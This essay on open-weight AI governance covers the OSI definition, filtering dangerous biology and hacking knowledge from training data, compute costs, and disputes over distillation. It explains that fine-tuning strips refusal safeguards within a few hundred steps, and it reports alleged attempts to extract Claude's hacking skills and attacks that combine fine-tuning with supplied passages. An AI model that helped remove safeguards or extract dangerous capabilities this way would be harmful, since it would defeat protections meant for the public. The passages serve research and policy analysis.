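*Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread by juliaferraioli on the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) own forum, argues for requiring the data. She wanted datasets with fixed versions that others could copy, so that people could train the system again. She conceded that a retrained model would not be identical, but said it should behave the same statistically. Others in the thread emphasised inspection. An academic who studies the openness of models pointed out that researchers had found hateful material in open image collections and test questions in open text collections,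 which they could not have done from a description. A critic replying to the OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024) argued that its definition ought to require the data, because the OSI says open-source users must be free to study a system and accepts that the data are essential for studying it.

Some participants also doubted that anyone could apply the weaker rule. It required enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and one participant wondered how anyone would test that without building one. Another objected that "data information" could mean data that nobody else could ever access. This participant argued that if the problem was a shortage of good open datasets, people should invest in those instead of lowering the standard.

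Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, defended the weaker rule by pointing to what people do with models. Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, compiles programs from source before distributing them, but Maffulli did not expect anyone to similarly retrain Olmo or Pythia, because retraining would be expensive and still produce a slightly different model. People who want to change a model usually fine-tune it. When an opponent cited RedPajama, a project that tried to reproduce the data behind Meta's Llama, Maffulli answered that its makers wanted to build a new model with a more generous licence, not to verify the old one. His reply is only half convincing, because RedPajama's makers did want the data for training, and Meta's silence about its sources hampered them.

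Maffulli's legal argument was better. Under a strict rule, Pythia, one of the best-documented models in existence, could have counted as open source until the Pile was taken down, and then lost that status even though nobody had changed the model. A participant from Japan said the same could happen there, because Japanese law may allow training on a corpus but restrict its distribution. The OSI later added that copyright differs between countries in ways few developers would anticipate, citing Italy's control over images of Michelangelo's David. It also said that very large datasets will always contain some copyrighted text by accident. OpenForum Europe, which supported the definition, considered the legal and technical problems of training data almost always beyond developers' control. A strict rule would also favour less careful developers. If two developers trained on the same photographs,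 only one that ignored the photographers' claims and published everything would qualify.

The OSI's board approved version 1.0 in October 2024 with the weaker rule, which still requires a detailed description of the training data. Developers must give the provenance of all their data, including data they cannot share, and explain how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. They must also list all training data that are public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them. The code must specify in full how they processed and filtered the data. Most popular open-weight models would fail either version of the rule, so the choice mainly affects projects that document all their data but cannot publish some of them.

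The rule as adopted would help the novelist a good deal. If a developer had taken her book from a public dataset, it would have to name the dataset in its description, and she could look for the book there. If the developer had bought a private collection of novels that nobody else could obtain, she would learn about the collection but might not learn whether it included her book. Outside groups could not train an equivalent model without making their own substitute for that collection. "Data information" therefore serves accountability fairly well if developers are honest, but the advocates of open data were right that it does not guarantee that others can rebuild a model.

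Reactions in 2024 were mixed. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called the definition a step forward with a gap that would eventually need filling. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) praised its clarity about what does not count as open source and predicted that the argument over data sharing would continue. In 2025 a rival group, the Open Source Alliance, set out to extend the older definition of open-source software to data. According to FOSDEM's *Open Source 2.0*, the group's supporters think the OSI's definition describes open-weight models better than open-source ones. Later that year, in the All Things Open session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the OSI described recommendations made to its board for an updated definition.

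TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that in June 2026 G7 technology ministers published a framework that rejected a simple division between open and closed AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has always maintained that a system either qualifies as open source or does not. Later that month, the OSI (2026) announced a two-year fellowship with Duke University to study models released since the definition and to bring the various parties together. Google is one of the fellowship's sponsors, and its Gemma 4 models are among those the fellow will analyse. In November, the OSI held the first of several meetings on the definition's future, announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). It has not replaced version 1.0 of the definition, which is now two years old.

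### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers usually make a model safer in post-training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. The safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

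O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left one model's training data unfiltered. For the others, they tried to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

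A language model drew up a list of warning terms from 24,453 biology papers on sensitive subjects. A simple program then searched the training documents for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two matches. More than 91% of the main corpus passed this test. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version did the same with the main corpus, but in the last stage of training it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which could approve harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

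The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about virology, genetic engineering and related subjects, which stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not very dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer in the original four-option test scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology showed no apparent decline.

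The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the sensitive papers. This took about 300 million tokens, 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. They also resisted fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled the post-training safeguards even though the text had nothing to do with biology. A company adapting a model for its own purposes could therefore disable post-training safeguards by accident.

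The knowledge was never in the weights, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model has to teach it the subject, and that takes good teaching material. The papers and test questions used in the study had cost their original authors more than 200,000 dollars to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, although they acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many and that further training would cost little.

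Filtering did not stop the models from answering questions about a relevant passage well when the researchers supplied it. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. This matters for agents that can search the web, although the researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it.

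The method also appears to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text, whereas precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents. This fits the results so far. Their models were small, were not trained to act as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. It is uncertain how far the result applies to models hundreds of times larger, which may be better at inferring the missing knowledge from what they have learned.

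Openness and filtering also conflict. EleutherAI published the models and the filtering program but, as a precaution, withheld the documents it had removed. Someone could still run the program on the same public source text and keep whatever it rejects. A developer can make this harder by hiding its filter, but then outsiders cannot judge whether the filter also removed, say, ordinary medical research on infectious disease.

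### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot applied a version of this idea to a far larger model. Its staff found material about attacking software in the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. They removed it from the reinforcement-learning tasks and the mid-training data, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen text.

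The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that these precautions lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model is therefore still much better at hacking than the one it replaced, as the precautions removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations.

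The effect was probably so much smaller than in the biology study for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering came too late to affect what K3 had learned in pre-training. Hacking knowledge is also harder to separate from the rest of a corpus than biology facts are, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can trace a fault through a large program to repair it has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and Moonshot deliberately kept general coding material in.

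Moonshot's scores also compare the two versions as they came out of training. They do not measure how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points, the test O'Brien and colleagues considered decisive. An attacker would need practice tasks in hacking and a way to score them, and a strong programming model might relearn the skills from fairly few tasks. Moonshot also filtered at a later stage than the biology study did, which is another reason to expect less resistance to fine-tuning, though only an experiment could settle it.

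Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This relative standard allows an open-weight model to become more dangerous as other models do. It may still be reasonable, since an attacker gains less from a model that is no better than those already available. The company also argued that open-weight models help defenders, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Attack and defence use the same skills, so the removal probably made K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful to a hospital looking for holes in its network. Moonshot weighed these interests itself, and outsiders learned of the decision when it announced the model.

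The two cases show that a developer can limit an open-weight model's dangerous knowledge in a way that people who download the model cannot. This bears on whether developers should release weights at all. A community can remove the refusals a developer added but cannot easily remove knowledge. One data scientist argued in the OSI's forum that people could do without the training data, partly because they can make a finished model unlearn specific things. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, existing unlearning methods are vulnerable to attack, often damage other abilities and are hard to evaluate.

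### Open corpora and the models trained on them

Companies do not control all the useful training data. Open corpora have supported research and successful models for years. The biology study, for example, used DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. If every corpus were private, only companies could have tested whether filtering works, and outsiders could not have checked their results.

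Volunteers once kept up with the leading companies in image models. LAION, a non-profit group that began as a grassroots effort, published more than five billion image-caption pairs. Tan and colleagues say that community-built models trained on such data, including Stable Diffusion, matched or outperformed similar models from closed laboratories when they came out. Leading language models have been harder to match. Marin's Snowball, for example, trails the best open-weight models of its size. The gap reflects differences in money, computing power and data, so it does not show that open text is worse.

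Legal limits depend on what a corpus contains. The Allen Institute for AI trained early versions of Olmo on Dolma, a corpus it first published under a licence that restricted use. After it switched to a more permissive licence, the critics in the OSI's forum disagreed about whether Olmo qualified as open source. One pointed out that Dolma includes an older web collection whose contents nobody had checked for permission. A collection's licence covers the work of assembling it, but its compilers cannot give away rights to other people's texts. K2-Horizon and Marin also draw on web text, so their published data may attract complaints like those that led to the Pile's removal.

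EleutherAI and its partners tried to avoid this problem with the Common Pile, a dataset released in 2025 that contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it, each with seven billion weights, which performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size that Meta had released two years earlier. The restriction also affects what a model learns, because public-domain books are mostly old, and openly licensed text includes much government material, scientific writing and code but little contemporary fiction or journalism. Checking licences is slow, and people who repost material sometimes attach an open licence they had no right to grant. Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together about 30 builders of open datasets to write down good practice for handling these problems.

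Baack argued that people can also learn something about closed models from open ones, because developers of both use similar designs and similar methods of choosing data. A researcher who finds that a common quality filter discards a minority dialect has good reason to suspect the same problem in private corpora. But this evidence concerns shared methods, so the novelist cannot learn from it whether Moonshot used her book, nor can security researchers learn which hacking material Moonshot removed.

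The training data that open projects lack most is records of how people use AI systems. Volunteers can collect web text and write example answers, but they have nothing comparable to the hundreds of millions of conversations people have on a popular commercial service. Open projects could ask people to donate their conversations, but those who agreed would probably differ from other users, and many of the most informative conversations contain things that people would not want published.

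## Control over computing power and technical knowledge

A group with all the data it wanted would still need many specialised processors, often for months, and people who knew how to use them. Developers learn much of their craft by running experiments on those processors, so a group that cannot afford to train large models also gets little practice in training them.

### What a training run costs

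Most developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A common formula estimates how much calculation a training run needs:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller computations but is accurate enough for a budget.

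Training a model with 32 billion weights, all of them used for every token, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations (6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion). Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so the run needs about 2 million GPU-hours, or 81 days on 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $4 million.

Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 13 GPU-hours and costs about $27. Pre-training takes more computing power and money only because it uses 150,000 times as many tokens. A hobbyist can therefore pay for fine-tuning but would need a sponsor for pre-training.

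Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and N counts only that part. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion weights but uses 23 billion for each token, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), so by this estimate its pre-training took less computation than the example. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, took almost the same amount of computation as the example by the same estimate. It uses 32 billion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

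The table applies the formula to four cases, with the same assumptions about speed and price. In the third case, AI Singapore took a finished model from Meta and trained it further on Southeast Asian languages.

| Training | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the example model | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2 million | $4 million |
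| Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | $2.9 million |
| Training a SEA-LION model further | 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 58,000 | $120,000 |
| Fine-tuning the example model | 32 billion | 100 million | 1.9 × 10^19 | 13 | $27 |

Training runs usually use somewhat more GPU-hours than the formula gives. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for the SEA-LION model. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model, the formula gives about 810,000 GPU-hours of pre-training. The actual figure was about 1.05 million, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which adds up the computing power and energy used for the Olmo 3 models.

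### What the estimate leaves out

The price of $2 an hour is now too low. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying about $2.74 an hour for an H100, and the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the example would cost between $5.5 million and $7 million.

A more serious omission is everything that happens before and after the main run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, gives elapsed time as well as GPU-hours. The team took 56 days on 1,024 H100s to go from the start of training to an evaluated model, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The last round of reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to unstable training. After releasing the model, the team continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make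 an improved version.

Even these figures cover only the runs that produced the released models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the final runs for the whole Olmo 3 family took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, while development took 6.8 million, more than four and a half times as many. The institute also used 4.9 million hours on another type of GPU, at the American public supercomputer Frontier, to generate synthetic training data.

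Those development hours roughly measure how much work it takes to acquire the know-how. A group that repeated Olmo 3's published recipe could skip most of them and do little more than the final runs. If the Allen Institute had released only the weights, the same group would have had to do much of the experimenting itself. Even with the recipe, a group that wanted to change it substantially would have to experiment, because a data mix that suits one purpose may work badly for another.

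*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose a data mix, trained about 7,000 very small models on different mixtures of text to predict which mixture would suit a larger model. It then trained larger models to check the predictions. The project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, of which about 34,000 went on the reported experiments and the rest on preliminary work and failed jobs. Anyone can now use the method. If a company ran the same trials privately, it would know which mixtures to avoid, while a competitor would have to pay for its own trials to find out.

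The estimate also excludes salaries, buying and cleaning data, and running the finished model for its users. For frontier models, these costs and the experiments far exceed $4 million. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the total cost of a new version reaches into the billions. He favours a large shared research centre and so has a reason to stress the expense, but few people in the industry would dispute the order of magnitude.

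### Who supplies the computing power

A group that wants to pre-train a large model normally has to borrow or rent GPUs from a provider that can withdraw them, whereas a programmer who forks a software library usually owns the computer it runs on.

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers of open-weight models have rented Nvidia processors in data centres elsewhere. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of such computing power. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another anonymous source expected the rule to delay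 Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, until 2027. These forecasts may prove wrong.

A hospital that already runs Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it, but the rule affects which models the hospital will be able to download next year. The hospital and the volunteers who adapt Kimi have no say in that, and Moonshot has little.

Donated computing power creates a milder dependence. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) observed that much apparently independent work on open AI relied on support from large companies, and that researchers without it lacked the resources to use the freedom that open licences gave them. A donor decides how large a model a project can attempt and when it has to finish. A project that hopes for a second donation also has good reason to avoid data that would embarrass the donor. Such influence leaves little trace, so it is hard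 to say how often it has mattered.

One reply is that any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation. A similar gain would cut the cost of the $4 million example to $1.6 million. Groups that want a model about as good as last year's, but trained on data they have chosen, can therefore expect to be able to afford one. This doesn't help groups that want one of the best models, because the leading companies use the same gains to train something better. Some of the savings also depend on training methods that the companies keep secret, and rising chip rents have offset part of the rest. The rent for an H100 rose by 35% in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

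Public supercomputers offer another way to avoid depending on private suppliers of computing power. BigScience trained BLOOM on one in France. Tan and colleagues also list LAION's training of image models on machines in Germany and Italy, and joint work by EleutherAI and LAION on Summit, an American government machine. In Europe, however, public bodies divided their grants among many national projects, which produced good models for particular languages but left no team with enough computing power for a frontier model. European teams have since begun to work together on larger multilingual projects. A public computing centre is still a supplier that decides whose applications to accept, but citizens have some influence over its rules through their governments, which they do not have over Nvidia's or Google's.

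Developers may also be able to train a model on computers scattered over many sites. In ordinary training, the GPUs exchange their results after every small adjustment of the weights, so they need very fast connections and are normally in the same building. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the formula above, that run took about a fiftieth as much computation as the $4 million example.

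Spreading training across many machines does not reduce the total computation needed. Somebody still has to pay for every GPU-hour, and slow connections may waste some of them. The attraction for a community is political, because if fifty universities each lent a few machines, no single one could end the project by withdrawing, and each would have grounds to ask for a say in what the model learns.

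### What weights reveal about how a model was made

Some of the knowledge behind a model is public. Researchers publish methods such as the one in *LinMix*, and a company that releases its model's weights also reveals the design, even if it publishes no papers. The released files must include the details people need to run the model, such as the number of layers and how it selects the weights to use for each token. Closed developers can keep these details secret.

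A recipe is the exact set of instructions for training one model, including the proportions of each kind of data, the pace of training at each stage, and the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning. A developer could publish all this, as the Allen Institute does, but most don't. Nobody can work out the full recipe from the weights it produces, because many different recipes could produce a model that behaves in much the same way. Outsiders can sometimes recover fragments, such as a passage the model has memorised.

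Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and cannot fully put it into words. When the prediction error jumps during a run, an experienced engineer has a sense of whether it will settle or the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint. A model's weights do not show any of this, but the training logs that the K2 team published show when it went back and what happened afterwards. A newcomer can learn a good deal from these logs, although they cannot replace the experience of several such runs.

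Whoever hosts a model also learns how it fails in use and how people misuse it. In 2025 and 2026, for instance, Anthropic noticed large groups of accounts sending Claude similar requests in a coordinated way. It could see this because all the requests passed through its service or those of its partners. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can test it for weaknesses more freely than a customer of a closed model can, and can also study its internal workings. But this doesn't show them how other people are using their copies.

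In the latest *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 37 in the first edition, in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14.

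The fall exaggerates the change in companies' conduct, because the researchers rewrote the questions, made several of them stricter and included different companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but in 2025 it gave no such figure. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points and Meta's by 29. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

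Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as other companies on questions about how they made their models. One likely reason is that business customers ask such questions before signing a contract and can refuse to sign if they don't get answers, while volunteers who download a model for free don't have that leverage.

### How Z.ai improved GLM-5.3

In August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, a model that shows how much a post-training recipe can matter. The model's Hugging Face page states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and that all the improvement came from post-training. Scores rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work; from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering; and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which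 tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

Z.ai did the extra training in environments, which are simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. Constellation Research quotes the company as saying that it had moved from tasks resembling coding exercises towards "real units of expert work". Nathan Lambert adds in *GLM-5.3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that Z.ai used more environments, more varied tasks and more computing power to train on them.

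Researchers outside Z.ai were already running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so they had nearly the same starting point as the company. But they could not have made GLM-5.3 from it, because they lacked the training environments, the computing power to use them at Z.ai's scale, and experience in combining many kinds of task in one training run. They had to wait for Z.ai to publish the new weights, which it did after a short delay for safety checks.

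Post-training needs far less text than pre-training. If it can change a model as much as it did in this case, a community that could build or buy good training environments would have considerable influence over how a model works without pre-training one. It might, for example, train an open-weight model on the everyday tasks of district nurses or small-claims courts, where a large developer sees little profit.

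Z.ai reported that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. The base model had not changed, so better post-training alone had made it better at hacking. A developer that filters its pre-training data therefore cannot assume that the filter will limit hacking skill later. To judge the danger, outsiders would need to know which tasks the company trained the model on, which they cannot learn from the weights or the scores.

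These claims rest largely on Z.ai's own account, and Z.ai ran many of the tests itself. Lambert thinks the scores are genuine but expects GLM-5.3 to be good at a narrower range of tasks than the best closed models. It cannot process images, and he notes that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, which raises scores more than general usefulness. The statement that every gain came from post-training also doesn't show where the training data came from, because post-training can include training on the outputs of another company's model.

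### How know-how spreads and how it accumulates

Technical knowledge spreads between organizations. Companies publish papers, partly because researchers want recognition for their work, and competitors read them. People who change jobs take their tacit skill with them, even if they leave every document behind. The founders of Mistral, for example, had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta before they started the company in 2023. Universities also spread skill. Z.ai's GLM began as a project of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Lambert considers the company's close ties to the university's many talented researchers central to its success.

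Developers can also buy parts of a training recipe. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that American data companies have been selling to Chinese AI developers, which may be buying many of the same training environments that their American competitors use. He heard this from industry contacts and is unsure how large the trade is. If he is right, a well-funded newcomer can buy some of what it would otherwise have to invent, though volunteer projects rarely have the money.

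Other developments keep knowledge inside the companies that already have the most of it. AI agents now do part of the research that leads to new models. Lambert thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often take months to release theirs. During those months, only their own staff and partners can use the best assistants for research. Agents may also help companies retain knowledge, because they can log every attempt in company files, including the lessons from failed experiments that a departing researcher might never have written down.

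But people outside these companies also use agents for such work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop software for training models and to research model design. Open-weight models are also getting better at this work. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, against 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Agents like these could give small groups skills they lack, but the groups would still need GPUs to run every experiment an agent proposes, which would limit how much they could use those skills.

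Closed companies have a clearer advantage in feedback from their coding tools, which record how programmers work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that closed developers will use this feedback directly in reinforcement learning, and calls this the first technical area where they can clearly dominate open-weight models.

Lambert finds it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open models by mid-2026, given how much more computing power their developers have. Knowledge may spread almost as fast as the leading companies gain it, or benchmarks may not measure what closed models do better. He thinks the second explanation is at least part of the answer, because closed models tend to be more dependable in everyday work than open models with similar scores.

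### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can be a cheap way for a developer to acquire some of the results of a recipe without knowing the recipe. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train a model from Alibaba, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Because the examples could be reused, o1, the expensive model, had to solve each problem only once.

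Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones without objection, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, the companies allegedly used resellers that ran large networks of accounts, including one with more than 20,000 at a time. The resellers allegedly mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

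According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and reasoning in several steps. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and also grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and other technical traces. In Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior employees.

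None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese developers and reported far more exchanges, including 151 million by Alibaba between May and July and 23 million by Moonshot. Two days earlier, the FBI and other American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting abilities from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

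People on both sides often treat three questions as one: whether the companies collected the outputs, whether that was wrong, and how much it helped them. The evidence that they collected the outputs is fairly strong. Anthropic has described specific methods and says that partners saw the same activity on their own services, although outsiders cannot inspect its records and it competes with the companies it accuses. The American agencies' statement adds some support, but it may draw on the same sources.

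Whether the distillation was wrong depends on how it was done, and the use of fake accounts is a better ground for complaint than the copying itself. According to the Reuters report, distillation is not in itself illegal, and Osmonbekov (2026) writes that American export controls did not cover it. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models without permission, and using false accounts is deceptive whatever one thinks of those terms. Companies that trained on other people's writing without asking have a weaker claim that their models' outputs are property. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books.

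The third question, how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up, is the hardest. It also matters most here because it bears on how far secrecy can keep know-how inside a company. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, data and model design. Anthropic's position is closer to the official's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 Anthropic statement that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them.

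Lambert does not consider distillation the major factor. His best argument is that modern post-training consists largely of practice in environments, and a company cannot get those environments or the systems for running them by copying a competitor's answers. This is only partly convincing, because a strong model can supply the tasks and scoring that an environment needs. Anthropic says that some of the companies used Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek allegedly used it as a grader. Distillation could therefore have provided some of the tasks and scoring, but the companies still had to build the systems and know how to use them.

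GLM-5.3 is a good test of the disagreement but does not settle it. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in June and July to Z.ai, just before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because the model's defences were too strong, and turned to an older Claude model. The timing makes it plausible that Claude's outputs contributed to GLM-5.3's progress, but Anthropic cannot see what Z.ai did with the answers or how well GLM-5.3 would have done without them.

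The effect of stronger defences may provide better evidence. One of the people The Business Times interviewed said that measures against distillation were partly responsible for the delay to GLM-5.5. If so, Z.ai had come to rely significantly on outputs from American models. But the company also released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in November, so its progress did not stop. The restrictions on rented chips took effect the same month, so it will be hard to separate the two causes of any later slowdown. On the present evidence, distillation probably saves followers a good deal of time, but it cannot replace the computing power and skill needed to use what they collect.

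The defences also affect people who do not want to build a competing model. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because the resellers exploited these most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data. Konwinski describes a policy that let Anthropic degrade a model's responses without notice when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. An academic who measures how a closed model behaves cannot trust the results if the company may have altered the answers.

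If Anthropic's accusations are correct, Chinese open-weight models may have passed traces of Claude's training into the text they generated for other developers' training data, and no provenance record would show this. Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, Kimi's users were sending their questions to another company without knowing it.

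## Whether communities can govern models they cannot rebuild

People who download an open-weight model get the finished product without most of the data, computing power and experience that went into it. One argument concludes that this leaves communities unable to govern such models in some of the ways that matter most. It has four premises:

1. To settle an issue about a model, a group must be able to change whatever causes the problem, check that the change worked and make it hold.
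2. If the cause lies in how the developer trained the model, this takes training data, computing power and know-how.
3. A few companies hold most of the data, computing power and know-how.
4. Releasing a model's weights does not pass these on.

If all four are true, communities cannot settle issues rooted in training on their own, though courts, governments or large customers might help them.

Downloading a model does not provide the GPUs needed to train one. A strong model can pass on some know-how by helping to train others, but only people who already have engineers and computing power can make much use of that help. The other premises are easier to challenge.

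### What a group can settle with the weights

Suppose a town council runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer residents' questions about housing. The council lets the model explain the rules but not decide anyone's application. Staff log the answers, read a sample every week and can switch the model off. The council has everything it needs to settle this issue because it concerns how the council uses the model. The table compares this issue with five harder ones.

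| Issue | What a group can do with the weights | What it still lacks | Can it settle the issue with weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for local deployment | Decide who may use the model and for what, log its answers, switch it off | Nothing essential | Yes |
| Support for a neglected language | Train the model further on text in that language | The text, which speakers can often supply, and some rented GPUs | Mostly |
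| Unwanted bias | Measure the bias and reduce it by fine-tuning | The data and ratings that taught the model the bias | Partly |
| Consent to data use | Look for passages the model has memorised | A list of the training data and the means to retrain without the disputed part | No |
| Tracing a hidden flaw | Find the flaw and perhaps suppress it | The data and checkpoints that could show where it came from | No, though it may find the flaw |
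| Recalling a dangerous model | Delete its own copy | Control over other people's copies | No |

Language support counts against the second premise. A model's weakness in a language comes from its training, but people can correct much of it by training the model on more text in that language. AI Singapore did this for Southeast Asian languages with roughly $120,000 worth of computing power, which a public institute can afford. Hugging Face (2026) found that models and datasets are used mostly in the regions that produced them, often because they represent the local languages best. It also points out that governments can fine-tune open-weight models on local data under their own laws.

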